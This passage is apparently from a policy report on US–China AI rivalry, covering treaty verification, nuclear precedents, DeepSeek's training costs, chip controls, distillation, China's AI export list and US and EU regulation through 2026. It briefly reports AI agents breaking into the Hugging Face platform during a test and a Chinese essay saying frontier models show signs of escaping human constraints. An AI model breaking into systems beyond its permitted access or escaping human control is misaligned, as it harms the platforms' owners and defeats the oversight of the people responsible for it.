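In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a treaty would have to provide even more assurance. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead unless a treaty made it more than 90% confident that China would hold back.

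The required confidence depends on how dangerous racing is. The example also leaves out the risk of war. If going ahead carried a separate 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and the United States would do better to hold back. Nobody can estimate these risks precisely, so two governments could accept the same logic and still make opposite choices.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty is easiest to verify when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from permitted ones and when that technology isn't integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But American companies develop their most capable models for sale, often with the same staff and data centres that might produce superintelligence. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what is being trained there. Katzke and Futerman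 concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that rivals would reciprocate a pause, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid. One reply is that a treaty could cover only superintelligence and leave drones and other military AI to separate agreements. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

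### Lessons from nuclear weapons

All three plans borrow from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a RAND study led by Benjamin Boudreaux that concludes Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

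If the United States proposed a freeze on AI while it had the best models and far more chips, China might see it the same way. Export controls could therefore make a freeze easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. A deal that let China catch up in some respects would be fairer, but American leaders would have to give up part of the lead that made them feel safe.

Nuclear history fits the deterrence plan best, since it suggests that agreement follows mutual vulnerability. But that vulnerability lasted because by the 1960s neither superpower could destroy the other's whole arsenal. A country could lose its ability to sabotage a rival's AI project as soon as the rival fixed a software flaw. AI also differs from nuclear weapons because it has many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. No AI disaster comparable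 to Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Nuclear history is also a single case, so it is more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for proving that the plan will work.

Nuclear history offers one modest precedent for cooperation. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing ways to keep AI under control for the same reason, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a dangerous system. But research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which the nuclear review also covers, suggests that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technology, because sharing it requires close cooperation that can expose secrets.

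### Was China racing in 2025?

The case for racing is much weaker if the rival isn't racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race, but they consider that assumption implausible and add that a country's own choices affect what its rival does. In 2024, even Aschenbrenner was predicting a future Chinese race when he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI.

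In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, argued that the story that China was racing came mostly from the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which had something to gain. OpenAI, for example, argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. A company's self-interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the company's claim false.

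The public evidence from 2025 mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government. Its "AI Plus" plan, published in August, focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released the weights of their best models for anyone to download, which would be unlikely in a secret race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

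The evidence about Chinese companies is more mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence and promised heavy spending on data centres. American companies had announced similar goals without a government-run project, so these statements are evidence of commercial ambition but not of a state plan to dominate the world.

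If Katzke and Futerman are right that a state project would be hard to conceal, the lack of any public sign of one is evidence that none exists, though a hidden project can't be ruled out. China discussed superintelligence more explicitly in its official statements in 2026, mainly as a danger.

The government's focus on practical uses is weaker evidence of what it wanted. A country short of advanced chips might focus on applications because it isn't interested in superintelligence, or because it can't pursue it yet.

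## China's AI progress and policy under the chip controls, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, gave the chip controls their first big public test. It released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both performed nearly as well as the best American models. DeepSeek had trained them on H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

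### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

A reported training cost of $5.576 million caused the alarm. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip-hours, priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier research, test runs, salaries and the cost of an R1-type model whose answers helped to train V3. The figure also assumes rented chips, and buying them would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, not including the cost of V3 itself.

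*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports DeepSeek's reported computing power for V3, which some people suspected was understated. The paper applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token (a word or part of a word). A routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the faster H100 (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). Meta trained Llama on roughly as much text, but it used 11 times as many parameters per token and took 11 times as many chip-hours.

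DeepSeek's engineers also had the chips exchange data while they were calculating, which hid most of the delay from the H800's slow links.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order, so a model near the frontier could have stayed below both.

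*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the best hardware controls can't completely stop a country from building near-frontier models. This is milder than another reading of these events, that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the gap in the first rule than about the revised controls.

The opposite reading was that computing power still held China back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Efficient methods don't remove that problem if competitors with more computing power can use them too. Suppose one developer has 100 units of computing power and another has 10. If the smaller one learns to do three times as much with each unit, it has the equivalent of 30. Once the larger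 one copies the method, it has the equivalent of 300, and the ratio is back to ten to one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could copy them at once.

V3 alone can't show whether cheap methods made the chip controls irrelevant. If they had, China should have caught up over the next two years.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that every frontier model on its Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. By late May, the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, were four months behind on average.

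China may have been as far behind American models in ability with a four-month gap as with a seven-month gap, because the frontier was moving faster. Epoch put the four-month gap at 8 points on its index. At the average pace since 2023, about 14 points a year, a seven-month gap also comes to about 8 points. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers Chinese models and the other covers open ones.

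The size of the gap in months also depends on how one measures it, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. China is three months behind if measured from the American model just above it, and nine months behind if measured from the one just below. A straight line between the two American models reaches 153 in April, which gives a gap of six months. The blogger prefers fitted lines. For a gap this small, the choice of method can affect the estimate more than actual developments in either country.

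Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* was much more favourable to China. According to Business Today (2026), it said the gap had "effectively closed", with R1 briefly matching the best American model in February 2025 and Anthropic's top model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026. In May 2023 the gaps had been 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a small difference in score can take months to close, and no Chinese model ever led Epoch's index.

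China had several strong models by the second half of 2026. Zhou (2026) notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. But such rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI was already testing a stronger unreleased model in July, so public comparisons may understate the American lead.

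Besides the chip controls, lower private investment may also help explain the gap. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out Chinese state funding, but with so much less private money, China would probably trail even if it could buy any chip.

### Chips, memory and lithography

Chinese chipmakers had not made up the shortfall left by the chip controls by late 2026. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output, under 4% of Nvidia's, reflects both the small number of chips Huawei could make and their weaker performance. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, would do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives them a score of 8,000 under the American export-control formula, about half that of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022.

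Manufacturing is a large part of China's difficulty. China has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so its leading foundry, SMIC, prints the finest layers with older machines in several passes. Each pass costs money and can introduce errors. To use invented numbers, if each of 30 extra passes spoiled 1% of the chips, about a quarter would be lost. Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang still called the best lithography machines a bottleneck in an interview for *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

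Tao reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew about 10% in the year to September 2026, from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers, measured in eight-inch equivalents. Those wafers include chips for cars and appliances, so the growth is weak evidence about AI chip production.

China's other shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei said it would use memory of its own design in the Ascend 950, a sensible response to the American ban on exporting such memory to China in December 2024. But the number of these chips it can produce will depend on how much of the memory it can make.

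Chinese chips are more useful for inference, which means running a finished model, than for training a new one. Inference suits weaker chips because a company can divide users' requests among many separate machines. By November 2026, a popular open-source program for running models supported DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Huawei chips. A halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 gave companies another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

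Chinese developers have continued to complain of a shortage of computing power since DeepSeek released V3. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek blamed gaps in the model's general knowledge on a smaller amount of training computation. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research. Companies have an interest in blaming a shortage for their weaknesses, but DeepSeek's explanation is quite specific and fits what developers generally find when they train with less computation.

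### Distillation

A developer short of chips can get some of the benefit of a rival's computing power through distillation. The developer sends the rival's stronger model many questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to produce text like the rest, all without needing the stronger model's weights.

Distillation can be very cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to improve much smaller models. At a hypothetical length of 5,000 tokens per example and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, buying that many would cost $40,000. American developers distil their own models too, so the practice did not begin with the chip controls, but a chip shortage makes it more worthwhile.

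American AI companies were the first to try to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, and in January 2025 it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies can close such accounts and block Chinese customers, but buyers can still go through resellers, and many answers end up on the public internet.

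Limits on distillation might affect the gap between US and Chinese models as much as chip controls do. Tao cites a CNBC report that the two kinds of limits together could widen the gap through 2027. But it's hard to know how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. It can't explain V3's low training cost per token, which came from the model's design, and training on another model's answers is a poor way to surpass that model.

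OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since 2024, partly to keep competitors from training on it. This also harms safety, because outside researchers find it harder to see how a model arrived at a dangerous answer. OpenAI might have hidden the reasoning because of American competitors alone.

### Domestic chips and open models

The Chinese government was paying for chip factories long before the controls. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion, so most of the 344 billion looks like a continuation of the earlier policy. Two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend, but they are enough to show that the 344 billion can't all be attributed to the US controls.

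The controls had a clearer effect on demand, because Chinese buyers could no longer count on foreign supply. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

Chinese companies' open release of their models is harder to attribute to the chip shortage. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI all published the weights of their main models in 2026, and Zhou notes that using these models costs between a few tenths and less than a tenth as much as using comparable closed American ones. A company without enough chips to serve the world has a good reason to publish its weights, because foreign users can then run the model on their own hardware. Open release also wins users and engineers abroad. But Alibaba was publishing models in 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s, and Meta, which has no trouble buying chips, released an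 open version of its best model in August 2026. The shortage probably added to reasons Chinese companies already had for releasing their models openly.

### New AI rules and a Chinese export list

China kept adding AI rules as the chip controls tightened. The tighter controls should have discouraged new rules if competition with America discouraged regulation in China, as Zhang argued about the 2023 rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law with a section on AI took effect in January 2026. According to the news site ifeng, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, though these plans were not yet law.

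Chinese courts have been careful not to burden developers too much. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability, which Yablonskaya (2026) summarises in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor*. Someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. The more a system acts on its own, the more care its developer owes, and the standard is stricter for robots.

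China also began to restrict exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) took comments until 15 November, but from the day of the announcement it required companies to register any export of a listed technology.

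The draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data", some high-performance agents for defence or critical infrastructure, and technology for generating malicious code. Permission would be enough for other powerful models. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, lists three tests, any one of which brings a model under the restrictions:

- training with at least 10^26 operations;
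- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten for ability.

The first threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from Biden's 2023 order and is now used to keep technology in the country. The second may cover more Chinese models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token, so it would have to train on some 160 trillion tokens to reach the first threshold, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

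The exemptions are broad. The list excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, as well as foreign use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. A commerce ministry spokesman, in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026), promised almost immediate licences for releasing a model openly. The same goes for running a Chinese-owned data centre abroad and for having a foreign factory manufacture a chip. The last two exemptions make most sense for a country that is short of chips and needs foreign factories and computing power.

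ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The rules restrict Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 more. Because the model is above the parameter limit and its weights are not public, Baidu would need permission to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

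The spokesman said the aims were to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Restricting malicious-code tools fits that explanation, but exempting open models doesn't, since criminals can download them too. The list would do more to stop foreign companies from buying unpublished Chinese technology. Rong connects the list with Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026.

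China would probably have restricted exports of its AI technology even without American chip controls, though perhaps later. Since 2001 it has kept a list of technologies that it bans or restricts from export. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, shows that in July 2025 China added battery technologies, in which it leads the world. The 2026 draft also covers solar panels. China had also used its control of rare-earth metals as leverage, but the technology list follows a simpler pattern, in which Beijing protects an industry once it has something that others want to buy. American export controls may have made such a list easier to justify, and the spokesman did mention that other large economies had controls.

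### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage about an intelligence explosion eleven days later.

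Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). However, the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

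In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, Zhong (2026) wrote in *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also blamed America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety. By then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, had already collected similar statements by Chinese leaders in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including one about keeping AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse".

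Much of Qing's essay is about international politics. Qing complains that "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, have repeatedly imposed export controls. Qing argues that this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. This is a direct claim by a Chinese author that chip controls also affect AI safety. The claim may be true, but it is also what Beijing would want foreigners to believe, and China attended the Bletchley summit and the Geneva talks while the controls were in force.

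China advocates an alternative order that gives the UN and developing countries a larger role. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in 2026. Qing criticises Washington for building small clubs outside the UN, but the new organisation would also favour its members, since China's commerce ministry has promised them easier access to restricted Chinese technology.

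Qing would begin cooperation with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That might work if governments had decades, but it would leave the danger Qing describes as the most alarming until last. Chinese companies were not waiting. Zhipu AI wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

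## Faster building and contested regulation in the United States and Europe, 2025 to 2026

On 23 January 2025, three days after rescinding Biden's AI order, President Trump signed his own. It made American dominance in AI official policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. Officials then argued that China must not win, and used this to justify both building data centres faster and keeping rules off AI developers. Construction went ahead very quickly, though mostly for commercial reasons. The campaign against rules was less successful, and three states passed safety laws despite it.

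### The push to build

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. Trump named China as a competitor and offered to use emergency powers to get the sites electricity. But the money was private, and builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024.

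The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's advisers delivered in July, begins with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power.

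The goals of the White House's AI Action Plan are nonbinding, according to *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Under the plan, federal agencies were to remove regulations that might slow AI, speed up permits for data centres and keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of frontier models for threats to national security. It thus used rivalry to argue for both lighter regulation and some safety work.

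On the day the plan came out, Trump signed a permitting order that aims to shorten environmental reviews for large data-centre projects and open federal land to them. It covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Democrats had also wanted faster building. Six days before leaving office, Biden had told the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for giant AI data centres, on condition that developers supplied clean power. Trump's order replaced Biden's and dropped that condition.

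Presidents can speed up only part of the process. Federal environmental review applies to projects that need federal land, money or permits, but most data centres stand on private land, where local governments decide on planning and utilities largely control how long a grid connection takes. If a project needed a one-year federal review and then two years of construction, cutting the review to four months would let it open eight months sooner, but a similar project that needed no federal review would gain nothing.

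Public research programmes also expanded. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission aims at scientific discovery, whereas the US–China commission had recommended a programme to develop AGI a year earlier. A smaller programme, the National AI Research Resource, has given university researchers access to computing power since January 2024.

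European leaders wanted to catch up with America and China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced an effort to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. The total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

### Rivalry or commerce?

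Direct federal spending on AI is small compared with US private investment, which The Next Web put at $285.9 billion in 2025. Biden requested roughly $3 billion for civilian AI research in his last budget, and the Pentagon's awards to four AI companies were capped at $800 million in total. The CHIPS Act's $52 billion, spread over five years, adds about $10 billion a year. Together these come to around $14 billion a year, or 5% of the private figure, and most of that pays for factories that make chips of all kinds. The private figure also excludes the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent in 2025 on data centres and other long-lived assets.

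Tax breaks add to the public share. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, instead of over six tax years. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, this is worth about $2.6 billion on $100 billion of servers. That might persuade a company that was undecided about buying the servers, but not one that expected to lose heavily on them.

The timing also suggests a commercial cause. The compute that developers use has grown at about the same rate since 2022, under two presidents with different AI policies. Epoch AI dates the faster improvement in models to about April 2024, nine months before Stargate was announced. A data centre that got its permit early because of the July 2025 order would probably not open before 2027, so the order can't explain the pace of 2026.

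Rivalry still matters. Once companies have more money than they can turn into working data centres, a permit or a power line can help more than another billion dollars, and the government can supply both. Investors may also spend more freely if they expect Washington to protect an industry it considers vital. Nobody has measured these effects, but the evidence suggests that commerce accounts for most of the pace up to late 2026 and that much of what rivalry adds will come later, through infrastructure.

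Security fears have sometimes slowed AI companies down. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its models offline.

### Why Europe postponed its rules

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised the EU's rules for technology companies. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider shift at such summits away from safety and towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

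On the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on who should pay when AI does harm, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Officials must have drawn up the list of withdrawals before Vance spoke, so the speech can't have caused the decision, though they may have expected American pressure.

The EU then made a much larger retreat, delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For most of these systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the duties were due to start in August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, had another year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both deadlines in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The National Law Review reported that the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The amendments moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August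 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

The Commission's official reason was that companies didn't yet have the tools to comply. The Act sets general duties, such as achieving appropriate accuracy, and technical standards turn these into tests that a company can run. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have met the duty. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Several countries had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

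Unfinished standards explain why the Commission moved the high-risk duties, but competitiveness better explains the rest of its proposal, which would also reduce paperwork for medium-sized companies and lift a general duty on companies to teach their staff about AI. Neither change was related to standards. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned the Commission in September 2024 that complex rules were holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out that week, but the Commission proposed its delay four months later.

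American pressure also existed, but it explains the result less well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy him, the obvious rules to postpone were those for general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the leading ones. The Commission's proposal left those rules, which had also taken effect in August, largely alone. It would instead postpone the high-risk duties, which also fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers. Five days after the Commission published the proposal, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick was still pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

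The late standards and the complaints of European companies would therefore probably have produced a delay even without Washington's involvement. Rivalry between the United States and China still played an indirect part, because both countries were investing heavily in AI and European leaders were afraid of falling behind them.

### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States the main dispute was over preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws. Supporters argued that American companies couldn't beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) describes one camp of Democrats that also wanted to embrace AI, both to beat China and for the jobs in data centres.

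| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing them | Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits against states and threats to their federal funding | Signed, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year override | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
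| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override of new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | No vote in the full House; revised in November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override combined with new federal duties | Not passed |

The 2025 ban conflicted with a Senate rule that limits budget bills to budget matters. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that, to get round the rule, senators tied the ban to broadband money, so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive certain funds. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, and some senators feared losing state laws that protected children and musicians. The China argument clearly failed, as all but one senator voted to remove the ban even though nearly all of them favoured a tough line on China.

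Trump tried again in December with an order that created a team of Justice Department lawyers to sue states over their AI laws. An opinion article on Common Dreams asked why Trump was offering China superior American technology if beating China was important enough to override the states. This inconsistency suggests that his administration had other reasons for wanting a single national standard, though it doesn't refute the case for one.

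Defenders of state AI laws got better offers in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that paired federal safety duties with a three-year override of those laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Parts of the draft went further than the California and New York laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer might have to report a critical safety incident even if it had harmed no one, and a catastrophic risk didn't have to involve a single incident. But the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that its sweeping override would do more harm than good.

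Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Its override of state laws was narrower and generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

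No committee chair or party leader brought any of these proposals to a final vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. By December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state frontier AI law.

### The states go ahead

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI during this contest. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in several states shifted their focus from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed a transparency bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents.

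New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's order against state AI laws. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

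These laws are good evidence that regulation is possible despite rivalry. They are weaker evidence that rivalry makes no difference, because they require much less than SB 1047 did. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and publishing a safety framework takes a few employees' time but doesn't delay a release by months. Many leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Legislators might have found it far harder to pass a law that visibly reduced companies' lead.

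The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also weaker against the three frontier laws, because they resemble one another and apply to a handful of rich developers. It has force for a small company that sells software in every state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance nationally and abroad. If other states keep copying California, companies could end up with something close to a national standard without action by Congress.

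### Security fears change the White House's position

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its staff kept testing models but paid more attention to cyberattacks, biological weapons and the AI systems of foreign adversaries, which officials could defend as national security work.

The administration's position moved much further in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock writes that officials had until then spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mostly dealt with safety laws by trying to override them. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release.

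The reviews were voluntary, but the government had other ways to block or limit a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and officials separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The directive used export controls, the government's main tool against China, to block American customers as well as foreign ones from an American company's models.

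In August five Democratic senators used the China argument against Trump, writing that unpredictable restrictions would push customers to Chinese models. They also asked what standards officials were applying and under what legal authority. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the senators had a point but that low prices and the freedom to adapt open models mattered more. DoorDash, for example, planned to use Chinese models for routine analysis while keeping sensitive work with an American provider. If Bresnick is right, clearer rules would win back only some of these customers.

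Accidents also changed the debate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Competition with China was no weaker in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, but the new evidence of danger was enough to move politicians who had been citing China as a reason to wait.

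### Three bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. AI was a prominent issue, but it didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about regulation and China, and it matters more because it determines who will run the congressional committees.

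By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

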